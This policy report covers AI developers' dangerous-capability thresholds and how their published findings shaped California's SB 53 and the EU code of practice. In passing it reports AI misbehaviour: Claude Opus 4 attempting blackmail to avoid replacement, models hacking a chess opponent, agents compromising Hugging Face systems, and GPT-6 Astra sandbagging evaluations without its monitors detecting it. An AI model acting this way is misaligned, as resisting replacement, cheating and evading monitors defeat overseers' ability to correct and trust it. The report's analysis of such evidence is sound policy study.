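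Next, the company judges the result. Anthropic estimated that an uplift of 5-fold or more in a realistic trial would add significant risk, while 2.8-fold or less would keep the risk acceptable. It applied similar limits to the written trial, although writing a plan is much easier than carrying it out. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was below the lower limit, and every plan still contained mistakes that would have made it fail, so Anthropic kept the model under ASL-2. An uplift between the limits, such as 3.5-fold, would have left more to judgement. At OpenAI, a committee called the Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model has reached the risk level indicated by its test scores.

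A threshold activation is the company's decision that a model has reached a threshold, or may have. The company then applies the safeguards tied to that threshold and publishes its decision, usually in the system card. Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards, for example, include automated classifiers that monitor conversations in real time and block a narrow class of weapons-related content. They also include more than 100 security controls to stop anyone stealing the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves.

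A company can activate safeguards without claiming that the model has the dangerous capability. That claim would require a test that measures the capability and that the model has passed, but a company can say "we cannot rule it out" whenever it lacks a test result showing that the model is safe. It may lack one because the model is dangerous, but the tests may also have become too easy. When a model answers nearly every question on a written test correctly, the test can't be used to show that the model is safe, but the score also doesn't show that a novice could do anything with the answers.

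The weaker claim can still justify some rules. In the illustrative calculation above, a rule that cost 1 was worth passing if the probability of danger exceeded 2%, and a rule that cost 10 was worth passing if it exceeded 20%. Suppose a company rules out a capability only when it puts the probability below 5%. If it activates its safeguards because it cannot rule the capability out, lawmakers can infer that it puts the probability at 5% or more, which justifies the first rule but not necessarily the second. Anthropic did not give a probability when it activated its safeguards, so lawmakers could not tell which rules its judgement supported.

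### Biology: warnings, then precautions

Anthropic and OpenAI both warned that their models might soon reach a higher risk level. In the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic reported "a substantial probability" that its next model would need ASL-3 safeguards. On 25 February 2025, OpenAI published the system card for deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports using an early version of o3. OpenAI rated the tool's biological risk "medium", the same as o1-preview's, but wrote that its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices" create biological threats, which would raise the rating to "high". It expected them to reach that point in the near future, and repeated the warning for o3 in April. That month, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning level for cyberattacks, which Google sets below the threshold for dangerous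 capability.

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had started preparing the safeguards although Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not need them, and it still did not know whether Opus 4 needed them. In its announcement, Anthropic said it would keep testing the model and might remove or adjust the protections if it found the model was below the threshold. By acting early, it could also improve the safeguards before they became necessary.

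OpenAI gave its first "High" biological rating in July 2025 to ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and described the rating as a precaution. It used almost the same words about GPT-5 in August.

Fourteen months later, the rating was still a precaution, and OpenAI had neither confirmed that its models had the capability nor ruled it out. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) treats that model as High in biology too, and says that laboratory studies might change the conclusion.

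### What written tests and laboratory trials show

The best-known written test is the Virology Capabilities Test, on which o3 outscored 94% of experts. It comes from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks. Each of its 322 questions describes a problem in a virology laboratory, sometimes with an image, and lists four to ten statements. A person or model gets credit only for choosing every true statement and no false ones. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions. The 36 experts SecureBio recruited averaged 22.1%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 55.8%.

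The scoring magnifies differences in skill. If every question had six statements and mistakes were independent, someone who judged 78% of the statements correctly would get only about 22% of the questions right, as the experts did. Someone who judged 91% correctly would get about 57% right, close to Astra's score. Astra would still have a large advantage, misjudging 9% of statements compared with the experts' 22%, but the raw scores make the experts look more ignorant than they are.

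OpenAI uses the virology test and three others to decide whether a model is High in biology. It compares the results with a strong expert's score or, for the tacit-knowledge test, with the answers experts most often gave. Because it trains its models to refuse some dangerous questions, it also calculates a score that counts each refusal as a correct answer.

| Written test | Number of questions | OpenAI's threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
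|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published laboratory procedures | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passed three of the four tests, but it passed the tacit-knowledge test only after OpenAI adjusted for refusals. The scores imply that it answered 38 questions correctly and declined to answer 16 fully. Without those 16, its score would be 38 out of 44, or 86%, which is still a pass. OpenAI thinks this test and the one on unpublished procedures may have become too easy, and is considering retiring both, which would leave one test that Astra passed and one that it failed.

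SecureBio's own assessment of Astra was also mixed. The model got the highest score SecureBio had seen on the virology test, but on two other tests it did about as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, or worse.

Written tests measure practical laboratory skill only indirectly. In June 2025, OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* mentioned investing in studies in which novices do harmless stand-in tasks in a laboratory. The most informative public result came from the trial by Hong and colleagues, which used models from around the time of the first activations and found that they gave participants no measurable advantage in completing the core tasks.

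That null result has a rough 95% interval of 0.2 to 2.8 for the success rate with models divided by the rate without them. The trial therefore makes a fivefold uplift, Anthropic's higher limit, unlikely on those tasks, and the top of the interval is about at the lower limit, where Anthropic stopped considering the risk acceptable.

But laboratory work is only one stage of making and using a biological weapon, and uplift at separate stages multiplies. If the models improved a novice's chances 1.4-fold in the laboratory and doubled them at one other stage, the total uplift would be 2.8-fold. The 2025 activations were reasonable as precautions, but the trial does not support the stronger claim that those models could help a novice make a weapon. It provides little evidence about GPT-6 Astra, which came out a year later.

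### Hacking: from "cannot rule out" to "meets"

OpenAI's cybersecurity ratings for its models rose quickly. In February 2025, deep research became the first to be rated Medium, and in February 2026 OpenAI released the first model that it treated as High. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, which it had not yet released, was Critical, the highest level in its framework. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

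OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security controls. On 1 September, OpenAI stated in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it now believed the model met the Critical threshold. It released the model two days later.

OpenAI took 25 days to go from saying it "cannot rule out" that a model had reached its cybersecurity threshold to saying that a model "meets" it. It still has not taken that step in biology. Much of the difference comes from what testers can safely observe. They can test in an isolated environment whether a model can break into a browser, but they cannot let novices try to make a biological weapon with a model's help.

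OpenAI first tested Astra on a benchmark of 41 known software flaws, and it scored 100%. The company warned that the model might have learned about some of these flaws in training, so it built a second set from flaws disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff. Astra far outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on these too. OpenAI's experts then gave Astra real targets and supervised it without offering ideas. It broke into a browser in 29 hours, but the experts found that this version of the browser lacked some of the public release's protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the public release. It also took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

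OpenAI had good reason to withhold the product names and attack details, since some systems might still be vulnerable, but outsiders therefore can't check how well defended the targets were. Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, had less dramatic results. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success on its hard challenges rose from 17% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% with Astra, but neither model solved any of the most difficult ones. According to the system card, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

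These findings leave doubt about whether Astra can break into "many" hardened systems, as one route to the Critical rating requires, because OpenAI describes only two such targets in detail. There is stronger evidence that the model can plan and carry out a whole attack, and a government test supported this three months later.

### The UK test of December 2026

On 1 December, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, published its results in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is a simulated company network. The institute's earlier network was small and weakly defended, with a deliberately planted way in, and no model completed it in the institute's tests until April, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. Zero Energy has stronger defenses and no planted way in. Constantin (2026) reports in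 *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the institute spent five months on it with the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer version that OpenAI also rated Critical, solved the network in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The five hours reported in headlines was GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run. The institute also saw both Astra models form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools, which it had not seen in its earlier networks.

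Twelve runs are enough to show that GPT-6.2 Astra can do this reliably under the test conditions. If its true success rate were 78%, it would have only about a 5% chance of succeeding in all 12. It is much less clear how well the result carries over to real companies. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists the limits the institute acknowledged. The testers had switched off OpenAI's cyber safeguards, and no security team was watching the network or responding. The network was also smaller than most corporate ones, with no cloud systems or real users. A setup error gave the models more internal access at the start than the institute intended, as though an intruder had already gained a foothold.

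The institute called its results "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models can probably do more than this test required. But because of the setup error, the test does not show that the models could have broken in from outside. The institute plans to test attacks from outside and attacks from a foothold separately in the next version. Despite these limits, the result is good evidence that the models can plan and carry out a long attack without human help, and the institute said it supported OpenAI's Critical rating.

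### What an activation gives a legislator

A threshold activation is a dated admission by the regulated company that a particular model may be dangerous. The company cannot later say it did not know, and a legislator can ask what it did next. An activation can also give legislators notice before release. OpenAI announced 27 days before releasing Astra that the model might be Critical, whereas Anthropic announced its activation for Claude Opus 4 on the day of release.

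The admission is credible partly because the developers accepted commercial drawbacks to guard against the danger. Anthropic's classifiers add moderately to the computing needed to run the model and sometimes block harmless questions. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, limited access to its most advanced hacking abilities, and warned users that the safeguards would interrupt some legitimate work. A company that was sure its model was harmless would have less reason to accept these drawbacks. OpenAI also paused some of its training for two weeks that summer, but for a different reason. Its AI agents had compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in an incident that did not involve Astra.

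A legislator can learn much less from the absence of an activation. The developer may have a harmless model, a higher threshold or worse tests, and an outsider may be unable to tell which. Even a careful company can have trouble ruling a capability out. OpenAI concluded that Astra was below Critical in biology because the model reached the threshold on none of four tests. The company set those thresholds itself, three of them after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it expects to revise them. In a biology test that OpenAI was retiring, some earlier versions of the model had worked out from a variable's name that only one answer was correct. OpenAI also found that when researchers set Astra up to do badly on evaluations deliberately, it could do so without its monitors detecting it.

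Companies also set their own thresholds for an activation. Anthropic asks whether a model gives "significant" help and OpenAI whether it gives "meaningful" help, so each company decides how much help is enough. The public can't always see how they decided. In the Claude 3.7 Sonnet card, Anthropic withheld some thresholds and results for weapons tests because it considered them sensitive, although it shared its full assessment with outside testing partners. For nuclear risks, even Anthropic received only general findings and guidance from the US government agency that ran the tests. A legislator who reads the card may therefore learn the conclusion but not how close the model came to a different one.

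A company can also change its framework. In February 2025 OpenAI could release a model only if its risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and it rated models on persuasion as well as weapons, hacking and autonomy. The September 2026 card rates biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, but not persuasion. Under the newer framework OpenAI released Astra, a model with Critical capability, because it judged that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The old rating measured the risk that remained after safeguards and the new one measures capability, so releasing Astra was not necessarily a looser decision. But a legislator who compared only the labels could easily misread the trend. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a critical post written on the day of the Opus 4 release, stressed that such frameworks were voluntary and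 that the United States had no binding rules on frontier AI.

Developers also have a commercial incentive to make a model sound powerful when they report an activation. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) introduces Astra as the most capable model the company has ever broadly deployed, and in the next sentence announces that it is the first to reach Critical. Some customers will take that rating as a recommendation, especially if they want to find flaws in their own software. The burdens of an activation make exaggeration less likely, but a developer might still exaggerate if the publicity outweighs them. The best check is an outside test of the capability itself. OpenAI's hacking claim has now been tested this way, with the limits the UK institute described. The company's biological rating for Astra still depends mainly on written tests, and the card refers only to previous laboratory studies,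 so a legislator has better grounds for relying on the hacking claim.

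## June to September 2025: How published findings were used to pass SB 53

In the summer of 2025, weeks after the first threshold activation, California lawmakers began citing developers' published findings about their own models in support of SB 53. This new, narrower bill by Scott Wiener requires large developers to disclose how they assess severe risks and what they find. Newsom signed it on 29 September, a year to the day after he vetoed SB 1047. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, it was the first state law aimed specifically at frontier AI safety. Lawmakers mostly read the findings second-hand, in an expert report and two committee analyses, and some findings lost important details in the retelling.

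### New evidence in the California Report

The working group that Newsom appointed after the veto released a draft of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on 18 March 2025, received more than 60 sets of comments and published the final version on 17 June. Some commenters pointed out that the draft's description of AI was already out of date, and the group added several paragraphs on new evidence of risk.

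That evidence came largely from the companies' own documents. The final version cites Google's early warning about Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's statement in the o3 system card, published in April, that its models were close to helping novices create biological threats, and Anthropic's decision to apply stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4, released in May. The OpenAI and Anthropic documents came out after the March draft. The group concluded that the evidence on weapons risks and loss of control had grown since that draft. Newsom had asked for an "empirical trajectory analysis", and the closest the group came was this list of recent warnings, which does not measure how fast capabilities were growing.

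The California Report omits context for a few findings. It states that o3 outperforms 94% of expert virologists, but not that it did so on a written test. It also states that Opus 4 had helped users source nuclear-grade uranium, without describing the test conditions or saying whether the help would have worked. In another sentence, an extra "not" reverses the source's meaning. The sentence says Anthropic could not rule out that the safeguards on Opus 4 were unnecessary, but Anthropic actually could not rule out that they were needed.

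The group could use such findings because it counted predictions as evidence, as well as observed harm. Its example is that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would cause extensive damage. The principle is right, but harm from AI is harder to predict than this example suggests. Physicists can predict a nuclear explosion from well-tested theory, whereas the group itself calls current methods of evaluating AI "nascent and ad hoc".

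Its case study of the energy industry is a better comparison. Oil companies had internal simulations that predicted climate damage, so useful evidence existed before most of the harm, but independent bodies could not check it. The group says it does not mean to suggest that AI companies share the motives of oil or tobacco companies.

The California Report advises policymakers to focus on marginal risk, meaning the risk AI adds beyond existing tools such as search engines. It describes the evidence on hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as growing but inconclusive. Some experts thought these risks were decades away, while others thought society-wide harm could come within months. The report gives this uncertainty as its reason for recommending rules that generate evidence, and it takes no position on any particular bill.

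### How the Assembly committee used the findings

When the Senate passed SB 53 by 37 votes to 0 on 28 May, the bill dealt with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. Wiener added the disclosure duties on 8 July, three weeks after the working group published its final report. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analyzed the expanded bill for a hearing on 16 July and a narrower version for a hearing on 11 September. Both analyses quote the International AI Safety Report on the evidence dilemma.

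The committee used published findings partly to show that the risks justified legislation. For biological weapons, it cited the classroom exercise at MIT. For loss of control, it described several experiments in which models had evaded human oversight or broken rules. In one, models losing at chess sometimes hacked the opposing program to make it forfeit. In another, from the Claude Opus 4 system card, researchers told the model that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer in charge of replacing it was having an affair, and the model tried to blackmail the engineer.

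The committee also used findings to change the bill. The July analysis quotes the California Report's warnings about Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, and notes that Google and OpenAI had both judged their models against thresholds. At that point, the bill required developers to describe their tests, but not which results would concern them. Wiener agreed to an amendment that required developers to disclose their thresholds too, so that outside experts could test models against the same thresholds and check the companies' reports.

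| Finding | What the test covered | How the committee used it | How strong it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's early warning about Gemini 2.5 Pro | Ability to help with serious cyberattacks | To justify disclosing thresholds | Good evidence that Google thought its threshold was near, but the quoted passage has no scores |
| OpenAI's warning about o3 | Several biology evaluations | To justify disclosing thresholds | Fair evidence of a rising capability, but no proof that a novice could succeed |
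| Blackmail by Claude Opus 4 | Reaction to an invented threat of replacement | As its most troubling example of loss of control | Good evidence that the behavior is possible, weak evidence about ordinary use |
| Cheating at chess | Whether losing models would break the rules | As an example of evading control | Direct evidence of cheating, but in a low-stakes game |
| MIT classroom exercise | Whether chatbots could help untrained students find dangerous biological information | As an example of lower barriers to biological weapons | Weak, with older chatbots, no reported comparison with a search engine and no laboratory work |

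The committee did convey some of the limits. It said that the loss-of-control behaviors had occurred in research settings, that experts disagreed considerably about the risk, and that the body of evidence was small but growing. It also said that chatbots might enable untrained people to make biological weapons "at least in theory". But it left out what a legislator would need to judge the blackmail test, such as how often the model resorted to blackmail and what other options it had. In July the committee wrote that the model "blackmailed the engineer". In September it wrote that the model had "indicated an intent to blackmail" the engineer, which is more accurate because researchers had made up the situation.

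The committee also did not mention that the classroom exercise was two years old. Its age makes it poor evidence about the chatbots of 2025, which might have given the students more help.

The committee overlooked two findings that would have served it better. First, Anthropic activated stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4, a decision reported in the same system card as the blackmail test. The California Report mentions this decision, but neither of the committee's analyses does. Second, Anthropic ran a trial of weapons planning with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

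Anthropic's trial was directly relevant to marginal risk because it compared a model with the internet, though it was small and tested only written plans. The committee adopted the California Report's question about whether models go beyond search engines. It wrote that a search engine might direct someone to information about the deadliest pathogens, whereas a frontier model could guide that person in making an unknown one, but it cited no study to support this contrast.

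The September analysis keeps the blackmail test but drops the warnings about Gemini and o3, probably because they had been included to explain an amendment that was by then part of the bill. It also omits OpenAI's first "High" biological ratings, which the company gave in July and August while the Assembly was considering the bill. A member who read only this analysis would have learned about the most vivid experiments, but not that three leading companies had warned that their models were at or near dangerous thresholds.

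### What the law requires

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the same figure as in SB 1047. Most of its duties fall on developers that also have annual revenue above $500 million. It addresses "catastrophic risk", defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The law excludes risk from information publicly accessible elsewhere in a similar form, which is its version of the marginal risk test.

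A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The company chooses its own capability thresholds, but the framework has to explain how it sets them, how it tests whether its models reach them, what safeguards it applies as a result, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it manages the risks of using its models internally.

The company must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new model. The report must summarize the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. The company can publish the same information in a system card instead.

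Companies must report critical safety incidents within 15 days to the Office of Emergency Services, the state agency that coordinates responses to disasters. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of model weights, for instance, counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring counts only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke the deception and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

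The law also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a specific and substantial danger, or a violation of the law, to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must give these employees a way to raise concerns anonymously.

Companies may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must say what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General request the full text of a safety protocol. SB 53 has no such provision, although the Attorney General could presumably seek the text in a lawsuit. The five-year rule therefore preserves evidence for a later dispute but does not give it to legislators when they are deciding what to do.

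Nothing in SB 53 prevents a company from releasing a dangerous model, but a large developer can face a civil penalty if it breaks its own framework. If a developer promises certain safeguards at a certain threshold in its framework, that promise becomes enforceable, though the law does not dictate what developers must promise. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered. A company can also change its framework, and must then publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

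### What the bill lost between July and September

The September analysis says that Wiener had narrowed the bill to address its opponents' concerns. Most of the changes came in amendments dated 5 September. The table compares the version the committee proposed in July with the law Newsom signed.

| Subject | Committee's version in July | Law as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability | A separate definition, which included assisting in a cyberattack | Merged into "catastrophic risk", which covers cyberattacks only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight |
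| Reaching a threshold for the first time | A report to the Attorney General within 15 days | No separate report |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Assessments of risk from internal use | Public | Confidential summaries to the Office of Emergency Services |
| Outside testing | Disclosure of testers' time, access, independence and constraints | Disclosure of the extent of outsiders' involvement |
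| Whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on these risks |
| Revenue of companies with the heaviest duties | Over $100 million | Over $500 million |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |

Google's warning about a model that could significantly assist people with cyberattacks had helped persuade the committee to require thresholds. But because the definition changed, the final law, on a plain reading, no longer covers a model that only assists a human attacker. It therefore does not clearly require a company to publish a threshold for that kind of assistance.

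The July version would have required an official report each time a model reached a threshold. The law as signed requires a company to summarize its test results when it releases a model, but the company does not have to notify anyone when an unreleased model reaches a threshold.

The committee had argued in July that assessments of internal use were particularly important because the most serious risks might emerge well before release. Companies now send summaries of those assessments to the Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they specify. Only staff with a specific need to know may see the summaries, which are exempt from the state's public records law. SB 53 expressly allows the office and the Attorney General to send incident and whistleblower reports to the Legislature, but it has no such provision for the internal-use summaries, so legislators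 have no clear right to read them.

The narrower rule on outside testing also makes the published evidence harder to judge. METR had about six days to test o1-preview in 2024, and readers need to know that to decide how reassuring its results were. A company can now say that outsiders took part without saying how long they had. According to the committee's September analysis, outside testers and auditors also lost their whistleblower protection when Wiener removed contractors from the bill. The final law omits the July version's ban on using contracts to stop outside evaluators from warning the authorities.

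The auditing industry was young and lacked agreed standards, which was a better argument for dropping the audits but still a weak reason to remove the requirement altogether. The committee, which had compared unaudited companies to students who grade their own exams, had already responded to this problem in July by delaying the requirement until 2030. The Legislature could have extended that deadline if auditors were still not ready.

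The Assembly passed the bill on 12 September. According to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes the next day by 29 votes to 8. Senators had little time to review the changes. The Senate floor analysis prepared for that vote still included a statement from Wiener's office that the bill let the Attorney General adjust which companies it covered. The September amendments had removed that power and instead required a state department to recommend changes to the Legislature each year.

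### The argument over disclosure

Anthropic was the only frontier developer on the committee's September list of supporters. In its letter, which the committee quotes, Anthropic argued that as models grow more powerful, companies could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programs to compete. A law would remove that advantage by requiring every large developer to disclose. Anthropic also said the requirements would formalize what it and several competitors already did.

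The argument is good because a company that tests thoroughly and publishes an alarming result may look more dangerous than a rival that tests less. The committee made a related point about system cards, which varied so much in detail that some models could falsely appear safer than others. But Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, since a duty it already met would require little change from it and would bind its competitors. Anthropic also influenced the bill's scope, because the committee cited its proposal for transparency rules when choosing the $100 million revenue threshold in July.

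The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, said they would oppose the bill unless Wiener amended it. In July they objected to describing security practices "in specific detail", which they compared to a bank posting its camera locations and guard routines online. They were right about descriptions of how a company protects its model weights. The final law requires a company to describe only its general approach to protecting them, and it allows redactions.

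By September their main worry was that criminals or foreign adversaries might steal the confidential summaries from the Office of Emergency Services, so a transparency rule could make the public less safe. They also wanted the law to exempt trade secrets and security information from disclosure, instead of making companies justify each redaction.

A central store of information about unreleased models would attract thieves, but a summary of risk assessments is much less useful to an attacker than the details of a particular weakness. The business groups said the California Report warned against this level of disclosure. The passage they quoted says that general details about risks can be public without undermining security, and advises caution only about specific vulnerabilities. In a later passage on trade secrets, the working group writes that companies can give sensitive commercial information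 to the government at little risk if the government keeps it secure, which supports the kind of confidential reporting the groups opposed.

When a company must justify each redaction, a legislator who reads that it removed biological test results for public safety at least knows that the results exist. Under a blanket exemption, the company could leave out sensitive results without saying so, and readers could not tell whether it had withheld a finding or had nothing to report.

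In July, the Chamber of Progress, another technology industry group, raised a more basic objection. It feared that companies might face investigation for what a model might enable rather than what it had demonstrably done. That objection would apply to any law based on evidence of capability rather than harm, but it is stronger against penalties for releasing a model than against a duty to publish test results.

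The opponents' demands were hard to reconcile. Both the business groups and the Chamber of Progress wanted the law to cover models based on capability or risk instead of computing power or company size. The business groups could cite the California Report, which cautions against generic thresholds based on company size and notes that small companies can build risky models, as the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown. But under a law based on capability, officials would need detailed, trustworthy test results to decide which companies had to comply, and the same groups were asking for less detail about those results.

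### Whether the findings caused the law or only supported it

Most of SB 53 does not depend on the findings of 2025. Wiener had proposed safety protocols, incident reports and whistleblower protection in SB 1047 a year earlier, when there was much less evidence. The working group had also settled on its approach before the findings of April and May, which it could only add later. Its March draft had sections on transparency and incident reporting, which commenters criticized.

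The findings most clearly affected the requirement to disclose thresholds. Even there, the committee cared less about how close Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 were to being dangerous than about how Google and OpenAI had reported this. The system cards showed that companies already used thresholds to decide when a model needed safeguards, so the committee could require them to publish those thresholds without inventing a new method of assessment.

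The wording of the law also suggests that the findings were not decisive. In the July version, the Legislature declared that there was "growing evidence" that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks, but in the enacted law it declared only that "there is concern" about capabilities that could pose such risks. Public evidence had not weakened in between, since OpenAI had issued its two "High" ratings. Lawmakers still wanted to be seen to rely on evidence of capability, and they added a declaration that the California Report and testimony at hearings reflect advances in capabilities that could pose catastrophic risk.

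The findings probably did more to help SB 53 pass than to shape its contents. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 partly for lack of empirical analysis, and the group he appointed to supply that analysis had since reported that the evidence was growing. Rejecting a bill based on the group's recommendations would have been awkward for him. Without the system cards of spring 2025, the group would have had less to report, and opponents' claim that the risks were hypothetical would have been more convincing. No one can know whether he would still have signed the bill.

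### Why the findings led to disclosure and not to limits

The findings supported disclosure requirements better than restrictions on models. The companies had said that their models were near a threshold or that they could not rule out a capability. Such statements were a reason to look more closely, but to restrict models, a legislature would have had to decide which capability made a model too dangerous to release and which test would prove that a model had it. The California Report described basing rules on the results of risk evaluations as promising, but said it was unclear which evaluations were trustworthy enough.

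Disclosure also cost companies little, because they already produced most of the information for their own use and several already published it. The state's costs were small too; the Department of Justice estimated that it would spend about $2 million a year enforcing an earlier version of the bill.

In the illustrative calculation above, a limit on a model causes a loss of 1 and prevents a loss of 50 if the model is dangerous, while a duty to disclose gives lawmakers the result of one imperfect test. The table shows how the value of each policy changes as the evidence of danger grows.

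| Probability that the model is dangerous | Net benefit of a limit without a test | Value of seeing the test result |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.5 | 0.29 |
| 2% | 0 | 0.69 |
| 5% | 1.5 | 0.37 |
| 10% | 4 | 0 |

As the probability rises from 1% to 2%, the case for disclosure gets stronger because the lawmaker becomes less sure whether to impose the limit and so has more use for the test result. Above 2%, the result becomes less valuable, and at 10% it has no value because the lawmaker would impose the limit whatever the test showed. Moderate evidence of danger therefore supports a disclosure law, but a disclosure law alone is hard to defend when the evidence is strong. The calculation is simplified, since disclosure also helps lawmakers choose the right limit and lets others check whether companies keep their promises. Still, it suggests that SB 53 was a reasonable response to the tentative findings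 of mid-2025 but would be a less adequate response if a company stated that a model definitely had a dangerous capability.

Uncertainty explains why SB 53 has no ban like the one in SB 1047, but not why the September cuts were made. Annual audits, reports of newly reached thresholds and details of testers' access would all have produced better evidence, so by the California Report's reasoning, uncertainty was a reason to keep them. The cuts were more likely political. Wiener needed a bill that the Assembly would pass and that Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047, would sign, and the business groups had objected to the bill's burdens and its risks to security. Some of their objections were sound, but meeting them left legislators with less of the information they would need to decide whether disclosure was enough.

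## 2025 to 2026: The EU code of practice sends the evidence to the regulator

California passed its disclosure law after several developers had warned that their models were near dangerous thresholds. The European Union legislated before those warnings, adopting the AI Act in 2024, months before Newsom vetoed SB 1047. The act left the details for frontier models to a code of practice, which independent experts finished in July 2025. Developers who follow the code must give the regulator far more evidence than SB 53 makes them publish, but the code requires them to publish less than SB 53 does.

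### A law written before the test results

The act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". Such a risk is specific to "high-impact capabilities" and significantly affects the EU market, either because the model reaches so many people or because it could harm public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because this threshold rises as the most advanced models improve, the EU did not have to decide in 2024 what a dangerous model would be able to do in 2026.

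Under Article 51, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer can contest the classification, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, can revise the criteria as the technology develops, as the law firm Taylor Wessing explains. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. Annex XIII lists what it should consider, including the size of the training data, the number of users, and the model's results on benchmarks and capability evaluations. A test result can therefore help bring a model under the strictest rules without a new law.

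Article 55 requires developers to evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The code describes one way to meet them. Following it is voluntary and does not prove compliance, but a company that follows neither the code nor a recognized European standard must show the Commission that it has another adequate method.

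This sequence makes the evidence dilemma easier for the legislature. SB 1047's supporters had to defend a restriction with the thin evidence available in 2024. The EU's legislators only had to accept that the most capable models might pose large risks, and could leave others to work out how large. But under the code, the developer still has to make an initial decision about how much evidence of danger is enough to hold a model back. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, can review that decision.

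### From identifying a risk to accepting it

The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) divides this decision into steps. The developer first lists the risks its model might pose, starting from five broad types, such as risks to public health and fundamental rights. It must consider past incidents and near misses, and relevant information from the AI Office and its scientific advisers.

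Whatever is on that list, every signatory must also assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model; large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. SB 53 covers versions of the first three but not manipulation. OpenAI no longer rates its models on persuasion in its system cards, but as a signatory it must still assess manipulation for the EU.

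The developer then tests the model, works out how harm might occur, and estimates its probability and severity. Testers must try to prevent sandbagging, and must be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the people who might misuse it. The code accepts estimates given as a range of numbers or as a word such as "moderate".

The developer decides whether a risk is acceptable by comparing the model with tiers it defined in advance. For the four compulsory risks, the tiers must be measurable and describe what a model can do, and at least one must be a tier the model has not reached. These tiers closely resemble the capability thresholds that Anthropic and OpenAI already used. The developer must also estimate when it will have a model that passes the highest tier reached so far, and give its reasons. These forecasts come closer than anything in SB 53 to the "empirical trajectory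 analysis" that Newsom asked for in 2024.

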